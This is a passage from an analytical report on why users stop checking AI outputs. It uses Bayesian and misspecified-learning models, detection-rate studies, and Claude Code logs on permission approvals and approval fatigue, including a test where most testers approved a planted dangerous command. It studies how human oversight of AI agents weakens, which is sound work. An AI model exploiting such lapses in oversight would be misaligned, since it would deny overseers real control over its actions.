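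Easily noticed errors are also the ones that users report and developers can most readily fix. If the developer of the bad assistant removed all its invented figures, the error rate would fall from 10% to 9% and the surfacing rate from 10% to zero. The analyst would have a slightly better assistant but no evidence of its remaining errors. The decline in Charlotin's numbers could partly reflect a change like this. Robert links to a news report whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. The counts are equally consistent with Charlotin's explanation that the tools have improved.

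The errors that surface can also make an AI look worse than it is. People are more likely to trace an error that ruins a deal than one that changes nothing, so the errors that surface may be more harmful than most. A user who assumed that a typical error does as much harm would set her checking threshold too low and check too much.

Sometimes only errors in one direction surface. A firm that uses an AI to prepare its bills will hear from the customers it overcharges, but from few of those it undercharges. It could correct the overcharges and keep losing money on undercharges while its customers seem satisfied.

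## Users who misread silence and clean checks

In the last section's main example, the analyst knew that only one unchecked error in ten would surface, so she drew only weak conclusions from a quiet month. Another user may assume that she would notice every error, and take the same quiet month as strong evidence that the AI is good. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but her model of the world leaves out the truth. Economists call this misspecified learning. The argument's third premise, that the user reads her evidence correctly, fails here, but that doesn't make her any safer. In Rothschild's case a mistaken belief stops changing, whereas a user with a misspecified model can grow more certain of something false as she keeps learning.

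### Silence that looks like success

The analyst has again stopped checking after three clean checks. She puts the odds that her assistant is bad at 0.75 and would resume checking if they rose above 0.8. As before, 10% of unchecked errors surface, but she now assumes that all of them do. She therefore expects to hear of an error in 1% of summaries from a good assistant and in 10% from a bad one. But a bad assistant's errors surface in only 10% × 10% = 1% of summaries, which is the rate she expects from a good one.

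Each summary without a surfaced error now lowers her odds by about 9%, ten times as much as it should. A surfaced error still raises them tenfold, but 99 silent summaries lower them by far more. After 100 unchecked summaries and one surfaced error, her odds that the assistant is bad have fallen from 0.75 to about 1 in 1,700. After 200 summaries and two surfaced errors, they are about 1 in 2 million.

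The first surfaced error makes her resume checking only if it comes within the first 24 unchecked summaries. Several errors surfacing close together could also make her resume later, which brings the total chance that she ever resumes to about 23%. She was certain to resume eventually when the surfacing rate was the same but she understood it correctly.

Her certainty also makes her harder to persuade. If her odds had stayed at 0.75, a single error would have made her check again. After those 200 summaries, a colleague would have to show her about 100 audited summaries, ten of them wrong, before she thought checking worthwhile.

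### Checks that miss errors

So far, we have assumed that every check finds any error present. Suppose instead that the analyst's checks find only some errors, but she thinks they find them all. Her firm requires her to check every summary, so she keeps getting evidence.

Let x be the share of checks that find an error. Finding one changes the natural logarithm of her odds of "bad" by ln(0.10/0.01), or +2.303. A clean check changes it by ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.095. The average change per check is therefore

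x × 2.303 − (1 − x) × 0.095.

These changes add up over many checks. She becomes certain that the assistant is bad if the average change is positive, and that it is good if the average is negative. The average is zero when x is about 4%. A bad assistant gets 10% of summaries wrong, so her checks must find about 40% of its errors for x to reach 4%. If they find fewer, continued checking will convince her that the bad assistant is good.

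This is an instance of a theorem that Robert Berk published in 1966. As Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) explain in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, a Bayesian who considers only false hypotheses ends up believing the one closest to the truth. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what she observes and its probability under the hypothesis. The critical detection rate of 40% depends on the hypotheses she compares, and is 51% for the first assistant in this report, with error rates of 5% and 25%.

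Giving up poor checks may do an analyst no harm in itself. A check takes five minutes and a missed error loses her 100 minutes, so checking a bad assistant is worthwhile only if she finds at least half of its errors. But an analyst whose required checks find only a quarter of the errors believes she catches them all, so she sees no reason to look for a more thorough way of checking or for another assistant. Meanwhile, the errors she misses lose her an average of 7.5 minutes per summary.

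### Two kinds of lasting error

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes players who each respond as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, so experience never contradicts the mistake. Rothschild's shop fits this description once it knows demand at the price it charges. So does the analyst who knows that no unchecked errors surface. She correctly expects to see no errors and is wrong only about what further checks would reveal.

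*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends the idea to people whose models are wrong. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a person does what is best given her beliefs, and she believes only those hypotheses in her model that best fit the evidence her own behaviour produces, even if the fit is poor. In John Nash's older concept, people also do what is best given their beliefs, but those beliefs must be correct.

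The table applies both concepts to an analyst with a bad assistant. She becomes certain only in cases where she hasn't resumed checking early on or where the firm decides for her.

| Her situation | How often she learns of an error | How often she would expect to with a good assistant | Where her belief ends | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unchecked errors surface, and she knows it | Never | Never | Unchanged, at a 43% probability of "bad" | Self-confirming |
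| 10% of unchecked errors surface, and she assumes all do | 1% of summaries | 1% | Certain of "good" | Self-confirming |
| 20% of unchecked errors surface, and she assumes all do | 2% of summaries | 1% | Certain of "good" | Berk–Nash only |
| Required checks find 25% of errors, and she assumes they find all | 2.5% of summaries | 1% | Certain of "good" | Berk–Nash only |

If the surfacing rate is exactly 10%, her false model predicts her experience perfectly, so she could keep records for years without noticing that the model is wrong. At 20%, careful records would show twice as many errors as she expects. She still becomes certain that the assistant is good, because her only other hypothesis, that it is bad, fits her experience even worse.

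More experimenting doesn't cure this kind of mistake. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises students after good performances and criticises them after bad ones. Neither has any effect, and each performance is independent of the last. Students still tend to do better after criticism, because a more ordinary performance is likely to follow an unusually bad one. The instructor thinks the criticism worked, so she criticises too much, even though she sees every result. Likewise, rules under which a user never quite stops checking protect her against Rothschild's trap, but not if her checks miss most errors and she doesn't know it. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) notes that earlier research has found such belief traps even where people have enough information to learn the truth.

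### How many errors reviewers find

A detection rate below 40% is realistic for some work. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. The study is small, but one would expect this response if the physicians assumed that drafts had no errors when they found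 none.

Experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), which tested a system of three language-model agents that rate teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in its output. That rate would be just high enough for the analyst to eventually learn that a bad assistant is bad, but about 14 times more slowly than with perfect checks. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. A reviewer who objected at these rates and treated every objection as a real error would count errors in 10.3% of a good assistant's work, and would become certain that it was bad. Noticing an error didn't always lead to a correction, since the experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

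Seeing the AI's answer can make a user's check less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%. So a trained reader who looks at the AI's answer and finds nothing wrong has not made an independent check.

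Other reviews work well. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician may recognise a wrong word because she knows what was said, but the survey adds that omissions can be particularly hard to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes, however, that the physicians in the simulation missed omissions and factual errors about equally often.

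The detection rate also depends on how long a check takes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With Lijo's illustrative value of five minutes for κ, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a two-and-a-half-minute check finds 39%. An analyst who halved the length of her checks without adjusting her expectations would therefore go from slowly learning the truth to slowly becoming certain of the opposite.

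In Lijo's model, a user who trusts the AI more spends less time checking it. Shorter checks find fewer errors, which can make the user still more confident. Lijo tested the link between trust and effort by having an AI model review briefs, comparing nine figures in each with company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may react less sharply to such instructions, and fatigue can also shorten their checks.

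### How people update their beliefs about an AI

The calculations so far assume that the user applies Bayes' rule exactly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this assumption in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a preregistered experiment with 240 US adults. Each participant did ten exercises in each of three tasks, choosing each time whether to use the AI's answer or give their own. The AI's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each exercise, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

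The researchers compared these statements with what a Bayesian would have said. They had estimated how firmly each participant held her initial belief by asking what she would think after one right or one wrong answer. Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

If the analyst gave all evidence half its proper weight, so that each result changed the logarithm of her odds by half as much, she would stop after five clean checks instead of three. The risk that she permanently stops checking a bad assistant would fall only from 75% to about 62%.

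But most participants didn't update in half steps. In *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same 7,200 exercises, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs didn't change. Those that did moved by an average of 0.95 of the Bayesian step, compared with 0.49 overall. Among participants who never changed their answer in all 30 exercises, estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

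Participants may repeat an answer even when their belief has changed slightly. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. One more correct answer should raise her estimate by less than three points, which she might not bother to report. The reanalysis can't separate such rounding from a real failure to learn. The figure of 0.95 comes from a selected group of responses, so it doesn't show that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they pay attention. Still, answers were more likely to change when the result was further from what the participant expected, and somewhat more likely to change after an AI error.

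Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task ten points more confident in the AI began the next about three points more confident, and the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. Some carryover is reasonable if an AI's abilities are related, and participants couldn't know that these were unrelated. Even a little carryover could matter to the analyst, whose believed error rate starts at 5.5% and whose threshold is 5%. If she became half a percentage point more optimistic while the assistant corrected her emails, she would not make a first check.

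Participants who thought the AI was more accurate used its answers more often. But they saw the right answer every time, whatever they chose, so the experiment measures how people respond to clear evidence, whereas most AI users have to interpret silence.

### Rare errors and short memories

Clear evidence can mislead people too when errors are rare. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble from experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. In one of their problems, participants chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had to discover the odds by sampling both options. The samplers chose as if the 20% chance of getting nothing were smaller than it was.

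Small samples explain part of this. If an outcome occurs 10% of the time, 35% of people who sample ten times never see it. A Bayesian with the right model would treat three clean checks as weak evidence. But people also give recent experience extra weight, so they can neglect a rare event even after seeing it several times.

An analyst might judge her assistant only by her last ten checks and stop checking when all ten are clean. If the assistant is bad, she is still certain to stop eventually, after about 19 checks on average. The Bayesian analyst has a one in four chance of never stopping with the same assistant, because she remembers the errors she has found.

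### When departing from Bayes' rule helps

A short memory helps a user who has stopped checking. Suppose again that 10% of unchecked errors surface and the analyst assumes that all do. If she is a Bayesian, she dismisses an error that follows a long silence, and has about a 77% chance of never checking again. If she instead goes by the last ten summaries, a single surfaced error puts her estimate at 10%, so she resumes checking whenever an error surfaces. She soon stops again, and in the long run checks only about one summary in six. With a good assistant, relying on the last ten summaries wastes roughly 40 minutes per thousand summaries.

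Overreacting to a striking error has a similar effect. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. Algorithm aversion is another such reaction. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people showed this aversion even after seeing an algorithm outperform a human. These reactions can lead people to give up a good AI, as the programmer did with her scripts. But if they check the AI's work instead, they get the evidence they need to correct the overreaction.

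In Lijo's model, excessive suspicion also wastes less time than excessive trust if the AI errs often. With Lijo's figures and an error rate above about 8.5%, a user who thinks the AI ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task compared with a well-informed user, while one who thinks it ten times worse loses seven. If errors are only just common enough to make checking worthwhile, excessive suspicion wastes more time, because a user who doesn't check then loses very little. The two losses are closer for the analyst, who either checks a summary fully or not at all. She loses five minutes per summary by trusting a bad assistant and four by checking a good one.

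Bervoets and colleagues show that caution can also help if it grows with experience. Their learner moves only a fraction of the way from her current belief to the Bayesian posterior, and that fraction shrinks as she makes more observations, for example to one hundredth after 100 observations. They prove that her predictions converge to those of the best mixture of her hypotheses, while a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis.

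A bad assistant makes errors in 10% of summaries, so the analyst whose required checks find a quarter of them sees an error in 2.5%. As a Bayesian, she would become certain that the assistant is good and expect to find errors in 1%. As a cautious learner, she settles on a one-sixth probability that it is bad, because 5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 10% = 2.5%. She still greatly underestimates the assistant's error rate, but she correctly predicts how often a check will find an error, which is what she needs to know to decide whether such checks are worth five minutes. Giving all evidence the same reduced weight would only delay the Bayesian's false certainty.

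A user might also notice that her experience fits none of her hypotheses. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who abandons her initial beliefs when she meets evidence they can't explain. Suppose an analyst assumes that every unchecked error will surface, and none does. She should eventually become suspicious, because even a good assistant has less than a 1% chance of producing 500 summaries without an error. She could conclude that she isn't hearing about the errors and open a few filings to find out, or she could conclude that the assistant is even better than she had thought possible.

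## How people decide what to check in practice

The argument's first premise is that a user checks only while checking seems worth the effort. In the examples so far, she stopped once her estimate of the error rate fell below a fixed threshold. Deadlines, employers and habits also affect whether real users check. The argument depends on whether these influences keep users gathering evidence about the AI after their error estimates alone would have led them to stop.

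### What people say about checking

In surveys, many people admit to using AI outputs unchecked. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content. It also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on outputs without checking them. Over half of the employees reported mistakes at work from relying too much on AI. Many of them had therefore noticed errors, though a survey can't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

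Software developers report more checking. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a report on the state of coding in 2026. It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing. So at least 48% sometimes commit AI-generated code unchecked even though they do not fully trust it. This is compatible with the first premise, since a developer can expect occasional errors and still think a check isn't worth the time.

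Records of developers' work are harder to interpret. Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which others can review before it takes effect. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. A human visibly took part in the discussion of only 16% of them. The rest had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents.

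Even in the 84%, the developer who ran the agent may have read its code before submitting it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that a quick approval may reflect confidence or a superficial look. Studies of one widely used dataset disagree about whether AI-written code gets more or less review effort. When people do review such code, they seem to take some care. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

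### How supervision changes with experience

If users stop checking once they have seen enough good results, supervision should decline with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this decline in the logs of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn these requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned them off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

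One would expect a gradual rise like this if users reached their thresholds at different times. But part of it may come from users changing a default setting that never suited them, as Anthropic points out. Users who distrust the agent may also give it up before their 750th session, which would leave a higher share of trusting people in the experienced group even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

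Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied corrections or missing technical context, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who works this way still learns about errors she can see while the agent is running, but not about a figure that the agent took from the wrong quarter without saying so.

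People can also be right to supervise an AI less when it improves. Anthropic's staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The logs of outside users record approvals and interruptions but not the errors users missed, so we can't tell from them which users were right to supervise less.

Later data suggest that many approvals involve little checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. But the requests are mostly for safe, routine commands, so users who read them carefully would also approve most of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else done, without having found a mistake.

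Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with its own automated reviewer, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Still, about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, when they had seen relatively few harmless requests.

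People may also check less when an output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to classify 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot from one week in January 2026. When the chatbot produced a document, an app or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked these outputs outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

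### Studies that recorded the checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded checks more directly. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

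Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. The true share who never checked may be higher, because the researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished very quickly.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the number of questions participants had already answered significantly affected whether they visited one. Participants were more likely to look a question up if they thought it was hard for the chatbot.

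These results fit a checking threshold quite well. People who start with enough trust never check, like the analyst who thought there was only a 20% chance that the assistant was poor. People who start with less trust check, find that the chatbot is often wrong, and so have good reason to keep checking. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment, so low trust may be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. A correct answer also earned only ten pence, which is little reward for the effort of a web search, so those who always checked were probably following a habit or what they took to be the purpose of the task. Their effort brought little benefit, because visits to ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers.

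The experiment doesn't show how people stop checking. Six questions are too few for a long run of checks that find no errors, and an assistant that is wrong half the time would rarely produce one even with more questions.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people checked more when the AI misled them. They answered questions about videos and could watch the relevant part or ask an AI assistant. With short videos, they asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video 7.9% of the time when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the rate rose only from 9.9% to 13.8%. The two experiments may differ because Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that often turn up in web searches and so looked plausible.

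Putting a source one click away doesn't guarantee that people will check it either. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references and clicked on even fewer. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with about 22% hovered over and 12% opened. The sample is tiny, and the students may have known some of the answers. But they were explicitly told to evaluate accuracy, unlike most people who read an AI's answer.

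### Automation complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), she argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skill they need for it.

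*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes automation complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work, without knowing whether it will. Automation bias occurs when people rely on the technology without monitoring and validating what it does. The paper also describes the "lumberjack" effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation makes people better at routine tasks but worse at noticing and handling failures.

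In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers run a simulated cockpit in which an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency arises because people have limited attention and give less of it to things a machine is already monitoring.

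That conclusion is close to the first premise. An operator with three jobs should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, so a decline in monitoring is an error only if she looks less often than the machine's reliability and the possible harm justify. In the theory, the analyst decides that checking isn't worthwhile and closes the filing. An operator's attention can drift without any such decision, and she may believe she is still watching.

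Early failures have a lasting effect. The theory also predicts this, because the analyst needs about 24 clean checks to offset one error. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them. The theory doesn't predict that difference, because a credible statement that an aid fails one time in ten is at least as informative to a Bayesian as experiencing one failure.

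Trattner's own model includes a reason why a warning may lose its effect. A person's estimate of the AI's reliability after n answers, of which m were right, is

(κ × stated reliability + m) / (κ + n),

where κ is the number of answers that the statement is worth to her. Suppose she hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives this the weight of ten answers. After ten correct answers in a row, she thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, and after 40 only 2%. The formula is for people who always learn whether the AI was right, and Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations.

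### Habits that keep evidence coming

Many people check some outputs regardless of their overall opinion of the AI. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, half said they require additional human review for high-risk changes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also concludes that whether people verify an output seems to depend on the possible consequences.

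This habit can free a user from the trap. Suppose that one in ten of the analyst's summaries supports a major decision, where a missed error would lose her 1,000 minutes instead of 100. A check still takes five minutes, so her threshold for checking these summaries is 0.5%. Even a good assistant is wrong 1% of the time, so she never stops checking these. If her assistant is bad, she finds her first error after ten of these checks on average, or about 100 summaries. In about nine cases out of ten, she finds it soon enough to start checking all the other summaries again.

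The calculation assumes that important summaries contain errors as often as the rest. If the important filings are also the clearest, she may check them for years and still overestimate the assistant's accuracy. People may also fail to check where errors are most likely. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks don't necessarily have higher stakes, but they involve more steps, and approving each one soon becomes impractical.

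A user can also check outputs that look odd, as some participants in the video study seem to have done, but she then learns mainly about errors that look odd. If her employer requires checks, she gets evidence regardless of what she believes, as long as she actually looks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that open-source projects with policies on AI contributions tend to have more extensive reviews.

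Users can also learn of errors by using the output. An analyst who copies a summary's figures into a spreadsheet may notice that they don't add up, and a programmer who extends an agent's code has to read some of it and may spot mistakes. Like errors that surface by themselves, these take no extra time to find, but finding them depends on how the user works. The analyst would lose this chance to notice errors if she handed the spreadsheet to the AI too.

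### Reasons to stop that have nothing to do with trust

Other influences stop users from checking even when they think poorly of the AI, because they make checking more burdensome without changing users' beliefs about the AI's error rate.

A deadline is the simplest case. Suppose the analyst has a client call in half an hour, and every five minutes she spends on a check now adds 12 minutes of work to her evening. This raises her threshold from 5% to 12%. A bad assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so she skips the check even if she knows the assistant is bad. After the call, her threshold returns to 5% and she starts checking again.

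The volume of AI output is a more lasting problem. In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that this volume may overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

But volume alone doesn't create a learning trap. Suppose the analyst used to get ten summaries a day and checked them all, but now gets 60 and has time to check only 12. The share she checks has fallen from 100% to 20%, yet she gets slightly more evidence than before. If she picks the 12 at random and the assistant is bad, she finds about six errors a week and will soon realize it. But she also misses about 24 errors a week, so oversight has failed. More information about the assistant wouldn't help, because she already knows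 it is bad. She needs more time, a faster way of checking, or fewer summaries.

Fatigue may explain why the testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Alternatively, the testers may have learned from dozens of harmless requests that the next one was probably harmless too. Testing them again the next morning could distinguish the two explanations, because only tired testers would be more careful again after a night's sleep.

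Users can keep skipping checks out of habit after their fatigue has passed and their beliefs have changed, especially when software saves the habit as a setting. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code users on the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without permission, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In all, 62% of users had either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. The analyst in the model decides whether to check each summary, so new evidence can make her check the next one. A user who has clicked "don't ask again" has to remember the setting and change it before she is asked again, so she may lose confidence in the agent and still let it run.

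Users may also lose the skill to judge an output. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. In a later exam without it, they did worse than students who had practised on their own. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Trattner also cites an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which reports a similar loss. Both studies concern the ability to do a task, but a person who can no longer do a task will usually take longer to check an AI's output on it.

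For the analyst, a check that takes 12 minutes instead of five has the same effect as the deadline, but the effect doesn't end after the client call. Slower checks can also make a trap permanent. Suppose she stops after three clean checks and her skill slowly fades. A year later, a colleague convinces her that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time. Her threshold is now 12%, so she still doesn't check. To make checking worthwhile, she would have to practise on filings until a check took her less than ten minutes.

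Usage logs give some idea of how much skill matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' knowledge of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices also abandoned 19% of such sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The ratings depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom, so part of the link between expertise and success comes from how expertise was rated. The paper also compares different people, so it does not show anyone losing a skill.

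The table sorts these influences by what happens to the user's evidence.

| What decides whether she checks | What happens to her evidence about the AI |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Continues, but only for important outputs |
| An odd-looking output | Continues, but mainly for errors that look odd |
| An employer's rule | Continues for as long as she really looks |
| Editing or reusing the output | Continues for errors that get in the way of her work |
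| A deadline | Stops until the deadline has passed |
| Too many outputs | Continues, although more errors get past her |
| Fatigue | Shrinks until she has rested |
| Habit or a saved setting | Stops until somebody changes it |
| Lost skill | Stops, and a new belief may not be enough to restart it |

### When checking is a matter of degree

The analyst either checks a summary fully or doesn't check it at all, but most people can also take a quick look. Lijo's model allows for this by having longer checks find more errors. It predicts that a better AI won't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work.

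Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the user finds it, and 600 minutes to put right if she doesn't. Finding an error therefore saves her 590 minutes. If the probability that an error remains in the draft is r, another minute of checking finds it with probability r/5. That minute is worth spending as long as

r/5 × 590 > 1, or r > 0.85%.

So she checks until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, however likely an error was at the start. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, this takes her about 12.3 minutes per draft. If 1% do, it takes 0.8 minutes. The better AI saves her 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through. Fewer get through only when the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, and then she doesn't check at all.

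This also affects what she can learn from errors that surface later. If she adjusts her checks correctly, clients will complain just as often after the AI has become ten times better, so a manager who judged the AI by those complaints would see no improvement.

The exact result depends on her reading for the full planned time, even after she finds an error. If she stops at the first error she finds, Lijo calculates that errors get through in 0.84% of drafts with an AI that errs in 2% of them, slightly more than the 0.60% with an AI that errs in 30%.

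Lijo has no data on people. In the experiment, the AI reviewer checked either all nine figures in a brief or none in 96% of 120 reviews. When its instructions gave an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three in four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and at 10% or more it checked everything in all of them. The costs in its instructions made a full check worthwhile above 4.5%, so it behaved much like the analyst with her threshold. The experiment couldn't test the prediction about errors that get through, because a full check found every planted error and so none got through at stated error rates of 10% or more.

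In Huang and colleagues' model, small differences in checking ability can lead to very different behaviour. A worker's effort in checking ranges from 0 to 1, and she finds a share of the AI's errors equal to

1 − 1/(1 + 2 × ability × effort).

In their illustrative figures, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Suppose a worker spends one point of effort on each task she does by hand. If her ability is just under 0.35, she does every task herself. If it is slightly higher, she delegates every task and puts about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking. She then finds about 35% of the AI's errors, and her overall success rate is 74% instead of 75%.

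A small loss of skill can also make a worker stop checking. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort, the worker always delegates, and she checks only if her ability is above about 0.18. At an ability of 0.25, she finds about 15% of the AI's errors. If her ability falls to 0.17, she stops checking, even though she knows exactly how often the AI fails. Huang and colleagues' only data on real workers are one clinician's records, and they didn't observe how much effort the clinician put into checking.

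*PA-User* combines trust, stakes and a limit on effort. Each check uses up some of the simulated user's effort, which partly recovers between sessions. If she wants to check an item but has too little effort left, she accepts it unchecked. The simulation sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for casual explanations.

When a simulated user updates her trust in her sources, she checks 34.5% of items, which is enough to keep her learning. Her beliefs about how reliable her sources are end up off by 0.162 on average, compared with 0.356 for a simulated user whose trust never changes. All 200 users are simulated, but the texts come from a collection of 85,449 real answers by people and ChatGPT. The 34.5% rate follows from the values chosen for effort, stakes and trust, so it isn't an estimate of how often real people check.

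## What reopens the question: new versions, new tasks and other people's checks

The argument's fourth and fifth premises assume that the analyst uses one unchanging assistant for one kind of task and that nobody tells her anything about it. In practice, developers replace models every few months, people give the same assistant very different tasks, and colleagues and researchers also test it. Any of these can give a user who has stopped checking a reason to start again, but can also leave her trusting something she has never tested.

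### An assistant that changes unobserved

Rothschild's model assumes that demand at a given price stays the same after the shop stops charging it. Peter Whittle dropped this assumption in 1988. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) explains that an option in a restless bandit can change even while nobody is using it. Whittle gave each option an index that generalises the one by Gittins and Jones. Choosing the option with the highest index isn't always the best plan in a restless bandit, but it keeps the calculation manageable. In *Restless Multi-Process Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Self-Driving Microscopies* (2025), the index depends on what the agent last observed about an option and how long ago.

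The analyst's evidence goes out of date in the same way. Suppose that on each working day there is a 1% chance that the developer replaces her assistant without telling her, so a new version arrives about every five months. Each new version is equally likely to be good (wrong in 1% of summaries) or bad (wrong in 10%). After three clean checks, she puts the probability of "bad" at 42.9% and stops checking. That probability then moves back towards 50%. After 25 working days it is above 44.4%, which puts the error rate she expects above her 5% threshold, so she checks again.

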